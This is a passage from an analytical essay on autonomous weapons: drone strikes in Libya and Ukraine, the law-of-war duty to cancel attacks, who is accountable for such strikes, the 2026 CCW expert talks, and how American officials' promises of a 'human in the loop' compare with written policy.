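If that account is right, people selected the group and the drones could choose targets within it. American rules would class that as semi-autonomous, and the 2012 clause would have allowed it. But the account describes what the drones could do, not how many lost contact or whether any hit an aircraft outside the group its operator had picked. Parked aircraft on a military airfield are also about the easiest case for such a weapon, because they don't move and few civilians are near them.

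The Libyan case is much harder to judge. Some analysts disagree with the manufacturer, STM, about whether Kargu-2 drones operating without a data connection chose their own targets when they attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters.

The lack of a link does not show whether the drones in Libya chose their own targets, because a drone that an operator has locked onto a convoy may also fly its last stretch without one. An investigator would need to establish, perhaps from the crew's orders or the drone's memory, whether anyone had selected the convoys. Without that information, the Libyan evidence shows only that the drones may have worked autonomously.

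### The V2U

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists examined intercepted Russian V2U drones and found none of the communications parts an operator would need to control one, but enough computing power to run AI software that recognises objects and makes decisions. If the specialists are right, nobody could have recalled these drones.

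CSIS, a Washington think tank, also lists independent target selection among the behaviours seen on the battlefield, along with flight through jamming and coordination between drones using visual markings. Witnesses can see drones coordinate, but target selection is more of an inference, because a drone that dives on a fuel truck looks the same whether it found the truck itself or somebody entered the truck's position before launch. Repeated attacks on moving vehicles would be stronger evidence, since nobody can enter a moving vehicle's position an hour in advance. CSIS says only that the evidence "suggests" a move towards full autonomy.

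Gwara Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that V2U drones attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. It cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in drones and electronic warfare, who says these drones don't need a specific target. A crew can tell one to fly in a given direction and attack the first warehouse it sees. The crew would then have chosen a type of building without knowing which warehouse the drone would attack.

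### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August the New York Times published an investigation of the strike that drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused with no human in the loop. That is true only if nobody died in earlier attacks of the same kind, such as those in Kharkiv.

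Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the evidence for the investigation's conclusion. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia minicomputers. The one in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so the Ukrainian experts could inspect its contents. They found terrain images for navigation, and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

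The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody could steer or stop the drone. They are weak evidence about who picked the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also be silent. The terrain images could explain the camera and the computer even if the drone did not select targets. Only the recognition code is direct evidence that the drone could choose a target, and its presence does not prove that the drone used it that day.

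Investigators believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that it picked its final target as it approached. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) likewise reports that operators had directed it to the site. This account fits the code and the terrain images and is probably right. The experts' best guess is that the final target was propane tanks. However, the Times showed photographs of two other drones, not of the wreckage from the fatal strike, all the forensic work comes from one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed any of it.

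Even if the reconstruction is correct, "fully autonomous" may be too strong. If a person chose that particular petrol station, the drone arguably picked only where to hit it, which the Pentagon might call semi-autonomous. If the crew instead sent it to a neighbourhood to attack whatever tanks it recognised, it was autonomous by the usual definitions. The reporting better supports the first version. In that case, a person made the decision that put civilians in the most danger, to attack a petrol station in a city, and without a link, nobody could reverse it when people turned up on the forecourt.

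This drone was built without a communications link, so strictly speaking it did not lose contact. The 2012 American clause covers links that fail, and would have applied awkwardly to it.

Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were trying out AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the systems' attacks. A week earlier, Small Wars Journal (2026) had discussed a claim by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that Ukrainian drones had full authority to choose and kill targets in a test, which Kyiv has not officially confirmed. Fedorov's remark makes Kokhanovskyy's claim more believable, but they may have been describing different events.

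### Does jamming make unsupervised weapons necessary?

The military argument for autonomy is that a weapon that needs a link will fail where the army needs it most if the enemy can cut that link. A force that insists on supervision will lose munitions and perhaps soldiers, while its opponent's drones get through. Both armies in Ukraine have acted on this argument for years. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, reports that Russia gave its Lancet drones machine vision in 2023, that Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, and that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on its target and resists jamming.

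Beskrestnov predicts that electronic warfare will eventually cover all of Russia as well as Ukraine, making satellite navigation impossible, so Ukraine will need another way to guide its long-range strikes. He also thinks it is only a matter of time before Russia's Shaheds use AI to identify targets.

He is probably right about the jamming, but jamming does not mean that drones must choose their own targets. A drone without satellite navigation can find its route with a camera that compares the ground with stored images, and a person can still pick the refinery or airfield from a map before launch. As Outlook India puts it, resistance to jamming does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon. The case for letting the weapon choose is strong only for targets that move or appear after launch. Even for those targets, some drones avoid radio jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, though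 this shortens their range.

Critics reply that links tend to fail where surprises are most likely. Jammers protect headquarters, air defences and troops on the move, so a munition that loses contact has often just flown into a place where the enemy is active and may be using decoys, and where civilians may be fleeing the fighting. The ICRC's worry about weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict applies most strongly here, because the situation is changing fastest while the munition's information is getting older, so an average error rate from a quiet test range would understate the risk.

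Lost contact also stops a force from learning what its weapons have hit. An operator who sees a munition dive on an ambulance over a video feed can hold back the next ten. Without the feed, the commander may launch those ten with the same fault, and could first learn of it from enemy television. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia came in waves, and if they reported nothing, their crews may have known very little about what each wave had hit.

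Whether a weapon should continue after losing contact depends on where it is. Over open sea or an empty stretch of front, a weapon that continues alone may do less harm than the artillery a commander would otherwise use. In a town, the likely harm is much greater, so a force should probably let a weapon continue only against its chosen target, and have munitions without one self-destruct or divert to open ground. Because the link may fail in the first minute, a commander should permit a weapon to hunt alone after losing contact only if they would have released it into the same area with no link at all.

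## The duty to cancel an attack and who answers for it

A commander who learns that a bus full of civilians is driving into a munition's search area may be unable to stop the attack if the munition has no working link. The law of war requires people to cancel an attack once they learn that the target is civilian, but it probably does not require every weapon to have a way to abort. The commander has stricter duties earlier, when choosing and releasing the weapon. If those decisions were reasonable, the munition can kill the civilians without anyone having committed a crime.

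### The rule and the states it binds

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions that attackers must take to spare civilians. Under paragraph 2(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Because this last test weighs harm against advantage, finding one civilian near a missile battery does not automatically require the attacker to stop.

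The protocol does not name the person who must cancel an attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol explains that the rule applies mainly to whoever carries out the attack. For example, a pilot ordered to machine-gun troops on a road must hold fire if the only people there are children on their way to school. The commentary says attackers who cannot see the target because of distance or darkness must be even more careful, but it does not rule out such attacks.

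The United States, Israel, Turkey, India, Pakistan and Iran are not party to the protocol, while Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France are. The ICRC believes a version of the duty binds every state as customary law, but the wording in its 2005 study of customary law is softer, requiring the parties to a conflict to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. Turkey told the CCW talks in September 2026 that joining the consensus there did not mean it accepted the agreed wording as settled customary law, according to a UN transcript.

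### Does the duty require a way to abort?

On the narrower reading, paragraph 2(b) requires people to act on what they know with the means they have. No one breaks the rule by failing to stop a munition that no one can reach. The history supports this reading. In 1977 every major army had artillery, unguided bombs and torpedoes that no one could recall, and the treaty did not ban them. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty applies only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel an attack.

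The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but its delegate agreed at the September talks that existing law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). The delegate said people must instead control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack.

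The broader reading is that the duty to cancel an attack requires a technical means of aborting it. This reading starts from the long flight of a loitering munition, during which far more can become apparent than while a shell is in the air. If the narrower reading were the whole law, a commander could escape the duty by choosing a cheaper munition that nobody can stop.

Other parts of Article 57 close most of that loophole. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and take all feasible precautions in choosing their means of attack. If a battery had two munitions that could do the same job, one with a link and one without, the commander would need a good reason to launch the one without. Enemy jamming of every link in the area would be a good reason, but the commander would still have to tighten the other limits or call off the launch.

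The United States is outside the protocol, but its Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* reaches a similar result. The manual says that legal duties fall on people, not weapons, and that the duty to take feasible precautions may be more demanding when a weapon's autonomous functions are more sophisticated. These precautions may include monitoring the weapon or building in a way for it to deactivate itself after a certain time.

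The narrower reading of paragraph 2(b) is therefore probably correct, but it gives commanders less freedom than it seems to. No general rule requires weapons to have an abort function, but a commander may have to use one that does in a particular attack if it is available and there is no reason to do without the function.

### When the commander has finished checking the target

Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They do this before launch when a person has picked a particular radar, but their duty is less clear when the munition will find the radar on its own.

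The ICRC holds that the user must finish verifying the target before activating the weapon. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this is impossible. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether a target of this kind is legally a military one, and singling out the actual object. A commander can do much of the first three before launch for a category such as "enemy radars in this valley". The fourth has to wait until the munition finds something, so in Sari's view the duty to verify continues after launch.

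A commander who has not finished verifying the target at launch cannot have finished weighing civilian harm either, because, as Sari points out, nobody can decide whether the harm from an attack is excessive before establishing that the target is military. Sari also cites researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute who consider it an open question how long an assessment stays valid once the weapon is running.

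Sari is right that a category is not a target. If verification continues in flight, his argument requires only that something be able to reject an object that fails the check. The munition's own software could do that, so the requirement is weaker than campaigners might hope. Sari expects people and machines to share the task, and he questions the ICRC's position that people may never delegate a legal assessment to a machine.

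Under the ICRC's stricter view, the user must be sure before launch, so they can use the weapon only against things that are almost certain to be military whenever it finds them. This limit makes the view more workable than it sounds. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects that are military only because of their current use, location or purpose.

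### A bus in the permitted area

This case is invented. At 10:00 an officer releases a munition, limited to two hours and 10 square km, to destroy military lorries on a stretch of road. The army has closed the road, drone footage from ten minutes earlier shows no civilian vehicles, and in tests the seeker rarely mistook anything else for a military lorry. At 10:50 the local police open the road to evacuate a village by bus. At 11:05 the munition, still within its area and time limits, hits one of the buses.

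If nobody on the attacking side knew about the evacuation, nobody broke the duty to cancel. Investigators would have to examine whether, at 10:00, the officer could have used a munition with a link, or allowed 30 minutes instead of two hours, since the shorter time would have saved the bus. The officer's weakest point is that people were still living in the village, so somebody might have predicted that they would leave by road. If the officer had considered this and had grounds to think they would stay, the release was probably lawful.

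Suppose that an observation post saw the buses at 10:52 and its report reached the officer at 10:58. If the officer had a link to the munition, the remaining seven minutes were ample time to abort or divert it, and the officer had to do so. Without a link, the officer could not save the bus that way, but the duty still applied to everything else the officer could control. The officer had to hold back any munitions still on the launcher and could have tried to get the police to stop the convoy.

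The case is harder if the report sat unread at headquarters until after the strike, because no one who knew about it could cancel the attack. Under the British declaration, neither those who knew nor those who could have cancelled broke paragraph 2(b). The duty of constant care would be a better basis for a complaint, because an army that releases a munition for two hours ought to have a quick way to get such a report to its crew.

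The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carried soldiers for a while and then returned to civilian service before the strike. A munition could identify the bus correctly and still hit a protected vehicle. Better sensors might not help, since the bus looks much the same before and after. Only someone who learned of the change and could communicate with the munition could prevent the attack, which is the best argument for the ICRC's restriction on targets.

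### Command responsibility and the commander's own order

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The test of knowledge varies between treaties. Under Protocol I, the test is whether superiors had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a breach was happening or about to happen. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined, the test is whether a military commander "should have known".

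This doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it applies only if a person under the commander committed a crime, and a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit one. An operator who recognised the bus on the screen and deliberately let the dive continue might have committed a crime. A commander who knew that this operator had done the same before, and left them at the console, could then also be liable.

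More often the commander would have to answer for their own order, and the obstacle would be proving intent. The relevant crimes in the Rome Statute are intentionally directing an attack at civilians, and launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read in 2003 as covering recklessness but not negligence. The officer in the example aimed at lorries on a road they had grounds to think was empty, so a prosecutor would have very little evidence of intent or recklessness.

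That changes if the officer knew what else the seeker mistakes for its target, as the Dutch councils thought a commander must. If the training had warned that buses on hot days can match the lorry profile, releasing the munition next to an inhabited village would look much more like recklessness. After the first bus is hit, everyone who has read the report has that warning, so a second release with the same profile over the same road would be far harder to excuse.

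This gives armed forces an incentive to keep officers ignorant of the weapon, since an officer who knows little about it is harder to convict. Officers must therefore have a duty to learn how it works. On a related point, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes measures in the experts' draft to give users a "functional understanding" of the weapon as a key part of human control. An officer who skipped the training could at least be disciplined for that, even if prosecutors could not prove recklessness.

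### Approvers, operators and developers

The officials who approved the munition should answer for the bus if they ignored bad test results or approved the weapon for roads after testing it only in deserts. But they made their decision perhaps years earlier and without a particular road in mind, so a criminal charge over this bus would be hard to justify.

The operator answers for entering the limits correctly and, if there is a link, for using it. How much blame is fair depends on how much time the operator had. Someone with seven minutes and a clear picture would have little excuse, but a supervisor with under a second for each of ten dives has no real chance to do the job.

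Developers are the hardest to hold responsible. Someone who writes a target profile in peacetime is unlikely to have the intent that war crimes require. Civil claims are difficult too, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from design-defect suits if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company had disclosed dangers it knew about and the government did not. A company that hid its seeker's difficulty in telling buses from targets would lose that protection, and the concealment would also give the commander a good defence.

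Under Article 91 of the protocol, the state is also responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation, but only for violations. If the commander, the operator and the approvers all took feasible precautions, the families on the bus may have no legal claim, though governments sometimes pay voluntarily.

The same problems arise when people fire the weapons themselves. Central Command disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootings of 2003, in which human operators fired the missiles. But a pilot who attacks the wrong target by mistake can at least explain what they thought they saw, whereas investigators of an autonomous munition's mistake have to reconstruct how it selected its target, because no person made that judgement.

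### What an inquiry needs

To divide responsibility for the bus, investigators would need records of four kinds:

- *Orders:* who authorised the release, under what authority and rules of engagement, when, and on what information. The drone footage needs its time stamp, because the age of the picture matters as much as its content.
- *Limits:* the area, duration, target profile, number of attacks permitted and behaviour on losing contact, as actually loaded into the munition, along with the software version and the test results for it.
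- *Sensor data:* the image or signal that produced the match, how close the match was, where the munition calculated it was, and what it had examined and rejected before.
- *Operator actions:* what the screen showed, when the link was working, every command sent, and the messages that reached the crew from other units.

The first two would show whether the release was reasonable. The last two would show whether the munition did what the officer had ordered and whether anyone could have stopped it. Without the message log, investigators could clear or condemn the wrong person, because in the example the whole case against the officer depends on whether the report arrived at 10:58 or 11:08.

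The crew can easily preserve orders and limits by storing a copy on the ground before launch. Sensor data is harder to preserve, because a munition that explodes on impact usually destroys its own memory, and one without a data link has transmitted nothing beforehand. Investigators could load the same software into an identical munition and test it on similar buses, but that would establish only that the mistake was likely. If the seeker relies on machine learning, even a perfect recording might show how strongly the bus matched a target without showing why.

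The Senate bill would require records of how a weapon selected its targets. According to a UN transcript, Mexico's delegate argued at the CCW talks that traceability and explainability help provide accountability. These terms mean that people can follow and understand how a weapon reached its result. The experts' final text omits both.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group's report contains "elements" for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, the first of which describes the weapons. According to the UN transcript, before the group adopted this description, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to all of it. The description therefore depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also stated that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping the attackers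 have determined, which matches the Pentagon's distinction between *that column* and any tank in the valley.

Earlier drafts required "human judgement and control", but after arguing over the word order, the group agreed on "control and human judgement". In the September debate, Israel's delegate said the old order invited people to read the phrase as ongoing human control of the weapon, whereas judgement might come through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one of several kinds of control that the law may require.

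The delegates came closest to deciding whether people must be able to intervene when they debated a proposal, apparently from Ireland, that people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout" the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, contradicted the idea of autonomy, and was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Canada thought people could act before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Bangladesh warned that letting people exercise control "directly or indirectly" could make their role remote or procedural.

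Singapore's example has the same limits as the British one about hypersonic missiles, but the objection seems to have prevailed. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, records In den Bosch describing a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, with measures to carry it out. Italy's delegate added that people exercise this control and judgement "directly or indirectly". Neither mentioned a capacity that lasts throughout the operation.

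The July draft had been more specific. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the talks, lists four components of human control in that draft: a responsible chain of command, limits on, for example, time, space and type of target, a guarantee that only a human can change the mission's parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The ICRC pointed out that some of these measures were already mild, because the draft required only that the user be able to do certain things.

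The final report seems to omit at least one of the four. France's delegate said the missing subjects included limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, legal reviews of modified weapons, and the practical side of accountability. Turkey was still commenting on a clause about mission parameters on the last afternoon, so the deletion probably came that evening. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

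It is less clear what happened to the deactivation clause. Neither France nor Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists it among the losses, though Panama regretted losing some of the guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. Even if the clause survived, it would be unclear whether it covers a munition already in flight, as it is with the Pentagon's governable principle.

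Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It says delegates removed references to predictability, reliability, ethical considerations and weapon design, as well as traceability and explainability. In den Bosch had already trimmed the passages on accountability. He told delegates on 3 September that one passage now contained only what was needed, without "interfering in internal matters", according to another transcript in the same United Nations series.

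The text is not binding. The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations.

### Whether a treaty would close the gap

Supporters of a treaty argue that without control, nobody can be held responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists the erosion of accountability among the main dangers. In den Bosch told Reuters in March that some states see gaps in existing law because it places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, ThePrint reported. The ICRC wants rules that go beyond existing law. Besides restricting targets to those that are military by nature, it would ban autonomous weapons that target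 people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would reliably spare civilians, the wounded and those surrendering.

American officials answer that people always remain responsible. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) summarises their argument that the law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precaution, that a fixed standard of control would hamper American forces against enemies who ignore it, and that commanders, operators, designers and approvers all stay accountable. In March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

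Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He considered human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. He also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm to civilians. They might do so in some cases, for instance by replacing an artillery barrage. But Russia's use of drones without communication links near Ukrainian petrol stations is a reason to doubt that the form of control should be left to each state.

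The American argument is correct that a munition cannot itself be held responsible, and no state proposes otherwise. But "accountable" can mean only that somebody's name is on the order. The officer who released the munition towards the bus is accountable in that sense, but has broken no rule. The argument also depends on operators monitoring the weapon and intervening when necessary, which they cannot do without a link. Even when a person approves each target, approval can quickly become a formality. The Lieber Institute article cites Lavender, an Israeli system that is not an autonomous weapon but proposed human targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent as little as twenty seconds on a target, with an error rate of about 10%.

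A treaty could change what counts as a breach, though it would not make anyone guilty of intending to hit the bus. If it required a stop function for long flights, or set a maximum duration near inhabited places, an officer who released the munition without that function or limit would have broken the rule at 10:00, whatever the officer intended and whether or not a bus came. Investigators could establish the breach from the orders alone. Those rules would also forbid some attacks that would have harmed nobody, a restriction that the United States and Russia refuse to accept.

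Before the review conference in November, Brazil and six other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters. The conference decides by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel was enough to prevent formal negotiations. The experts' new two-year mandate is therefore to "develop" an instrument rather than "negotiate" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews adds that the group may recommend a binding protocol, but that any one of the treaty's 128 parties can block it.

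## Testing officials' statements against the written rules

American officials often promise that a human is "in the loop" when the armed forces use AI to kill. But no public American rule requires a person to approve each attack with a conventional weapon. Such a promise therefore describes either current practice or the speaker's own opinion, and the next official can abandon it without changing any written policy.

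### Four questions to ask

Someone who hears that "a human is always in the loop" should ask:

- Which decision does the human make?
- Which weapons does the speaker mean?
- Is the speaker describing present practice or a lasting rule?
- Which binding text supports the claim?

The decision matters most, because people make several of them before a weapon hits anything. Depending on which one the speaker has in mind, the same sentence can be true of very different weapons:

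| If the human decides… | …the sentence is true of, for example, |
|---|---|
| whether to approve the design | any weapon that has passed its review |
| whether to order the release | the Harpy, which then picks its own radars |
| whether to stop an attack | Phalanx in automatic mode, if the crew reacts in time |
| whether to approve each attack | the Harop, as its manufacturer advertises it |

Most listeners probably imagine approval of each attack, but an official who knows Directive 3000.09 may mean the order to release.

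The wording can also leave out many weapons. A promise about "AI" may not cover Patriot or the Harpy, whose automatic modes are decades older than today's AI models. A promise about "lethal" decisions may not cover an attack on a drone or an empty vehicle. A statement in the present tense may truthfully describe current practice, but that practice can change by next year. If no written rule supports a promise, an officer who ignores it breaks no rule, even if the promise was sincere.

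### Approval of every attack

On 18 July 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior American officer, gave the best-known statement of this position. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Senator Gary Peters told him that under Directive 3000.09 the Pentagon would not let a machine take lethal action without a human operator in the decision-making loop. Selva predicted a "raucous debate" inside the Pentagon about this restriction and called himself "an advocate for keeping that restriction". He reasoned that Americans take their values to war, and that the law of war requires them to use force proportionately and with discrimination. Otherwise, he feared, they might unleash "a set of robots that we do not know how to control", though he thought that was a long way off.

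The 2012 directive, then in force, let senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets, so the restriction Selva wanted to keep did not exist. Peters had misdescribed the directive, and Selva did not correct him.

Selva was clear that people should decide whether to take a human life, but less clear about which weapons he meant. Scharre (2017), in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*, noted that week that more than thirty countries had defensive weapons that could engage incoming threats automatically under supervision, and that Israel had sold the Harpy to five countries. A Harpy that hits a radar may kill the radar crew, so on Selva's principle a person should approve that attack too.

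Selva's colleagues did not all agree with him. Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* (2017) recalls that Ash Carter, a former defense secretary, had held that humans must always be in the loop, while Carter's head of acquisition, Frank Kendall, publicly doubted this. The article adds that Selva found Kendall's argument "very compelling". In the transcript, Selva used those words about what AI and robotics could do for the speed of command, and his answer did not mention Kendall.

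In April 2026 President Trump told Time magazine that humans would always make lethal decisions. Good Morning America quotes him as saying "I wouldn't allow AI to do it" because "it's a decision that a president has to make". No president approves every drone strike, so he was probably thinking of the most serious decisions. Unlike a general, he could have made this a binding order. But the memorandum he signed two months later calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out, as Small Wars Journal notes.

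Vice President Vance also called for keeping life-and-death decisions in human hands, according to ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). ARI, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to put this into law by giving members of the armed forces "final decision-making authority" over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Even that wording might not require a person to approve each attack, because an officer who orders a release has arguably made the final decision to use the weapon.

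On 30 April 2026, during the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Senator Mike Rounds that "there is a human in the loop on decisions that are made", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript (2026). Senator Jacky Rosen then asked whether there would *always* be one when the military uses AI for lethal targeting. Hegseth replied, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions." Rosen pressed him, and the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, suggested that the answer was yes. Hegseth said, "The answer is we follow the law, absolutely," and moments later, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

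He therefore described present practice but avoided promising that it would last. Following the law would not guarantee this, because the law does not require a human in the loop. Rosen had just read him the directive's clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this phrase does not mean that a weapon operates with a human in the loop. Hegseth also said "that is part of our terms of service anyway". He may have meant the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, but those contracts are not orders to commanders.

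The Pentagon official who promised Bloomberg in June that a human would be in the loop for "critical operational decisions" sounded firmer. According to NDTV, the official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of "every decision". The published reply cites no rule. The word "critical" lets the Pentagon choose which decisions count. The claim about targets can be accurate only if "AI technologies" excludes the automatic modes of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx. It is also in the present tense, although the revised targeting doctrine also addresses the future.

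Soldiers have given more practical reasons for this position. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his time leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. He argues that soldiers use context to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and that software cannot do the same. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea.

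Ramos's main story supports his argument less well than he thinks. In August 2009, about twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. A machine that received the same reports could easily have made the same mistake. The story is better evidence for accountability, because Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

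Even a true statement that a person approves attacks may not show that the person has real control over them. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval may not be enough, because AI that identifies and recommends targets leaves less time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The people who approve attacks also need help to do it well. At the April hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand accused Hegseth of cutting by 90% the division that helps the armed forces avoid hitting civilians. He answered that every necessary resource was available but did not address the figure.

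### Supervision with a veto

*Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts expected that faster machines would reduce people to supervisors. Two senior officials had already said this could happen.

AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* reports that on 22 April 2021 General John Murray, who led the US Army's modernisation command, asked whether a person facing a swarm of 100 drones could "make 100 individual engagement decisions", and whether a human in the loop was necessary when the target was a machine.

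A calculation with invented numbers suggests he was right to worry. If a radar detects the swarm 4 km away and the drones fly at 40 m/s, the crew has 100 seconds. One person taking 4 seconds per judgement could assess about 25 of the 100 drones before the rest arrived. Three more people would help only if they could divide up the swarm without delay.

Murray told the conference that a human must be part of any decision to have "a lethal effect against another human", according to Breaking Defense. He correctly called this requirement "well within our current policies", since a commander may always be stricter than policy demands. The article went further and described his requirement as official policy. Three years later, Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) correctly reported that the Pentagon had never required a human in the loop for lethal force.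 Murray's distinction between people and other targets is close to the one in the directive's exemptions for defensive weapons, but senior officials may still approve an autonomous weapon that targets people.

Murray held this position even though he thought the machines were becoming more accurate. During the Cold War, the Army considered a tank gunner ready for battle if he could tell friendly from enemy vehicles on flash cards 80% of the time. Murray said that experimental algorithms now reached about 98.8%. The algorithm would still only recommend a target, and a soldier would pull the trigger.

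At another event, Murray suggested that a person might have to make the "first decision" in defending against a swarm but could not keep up after that, Warrior Maven reports. This is closer to judgement at release than to supervision, because the person starts the defence and the machine handles the individual drones. Murray also called for a debate and said that the Army is bound by policy that lawmakers set, although the Pentagon had written this policy itself.

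Frank Kendall's position has changed more. He first doubted Carter's rule because American forces that waited for people could be at a huge disadvantage against an enemy that let AI make lethal decisions. By December 2023 he was Air Force secretary, and he put it more bluntly: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he accepted that people could supervise the AI but warned that they would also lose if they tried to intervene.

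Defense One (2023) reports that he also dismissed the notion of a "rogue robot" that shoots everything in sight, and stressed that governments enforce laws against people, not machines. SpaceNews, whose account includes one of his remarks from the same forum, reports that he promised a human in the loop for lethal decisions. That promise is consistent with his warning only if the lethal decision comes before the fight, for instance when an officer orders the release.

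In July 2024 Kendall told Breaking Defense that American policy was "to have meaningful human control of the application of force" and that the government would keep it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from campaigners and is not in the directive. Kendall admitted that this standard left "a lot of gray space" about how certain a force must be of a threat before it fires. He was more troubled by the question of whom to hold accountable, and he listed the user, the designer, the tester and the chain of command without choosing among them.

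In July 2026, out of office, he went further and said that people should "let the AI do it" once AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill" and people are confident that it is (Military Times, 2026). This would give machines the decision that Selva and Murray reserved for people. His main reason used to be speed, but he now argues that machines may be more accurate and are never tired or afraid.

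Kendall wants the machine to start out better than a person at their best, but his examples fall far short of that standard. He flew in an F-16 whose AI handled the aircraft as well as an experienced pilot, but that tested only its flying. He also imagines AI being perfect at deciding whether to shoot pop-up targets on a rifle range, where somebody has already labelled every target. Nobody has labelled the people in a village, and if it is unclear afterwards who was a fighter, nobody can reliably measure how often the machine chose correctly.

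### Judgement exercised at release

Directive 3000.09 takes this position, so officials who stay close to its wording describe the rules most accurately. Besides the American objection to any fixed standard of control, their main reason for the position is that a commander can make a lawful decision in advance.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose in 2026 that the critical distinction was between AI supporting the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI controlling it. He called "appropriate human judgment over the use of force" the standard that matters. He quoted the standard correctly, but it does not ensure that AI only supports the kill chain, because a commander can meet it and still leave the last steps to the munition.

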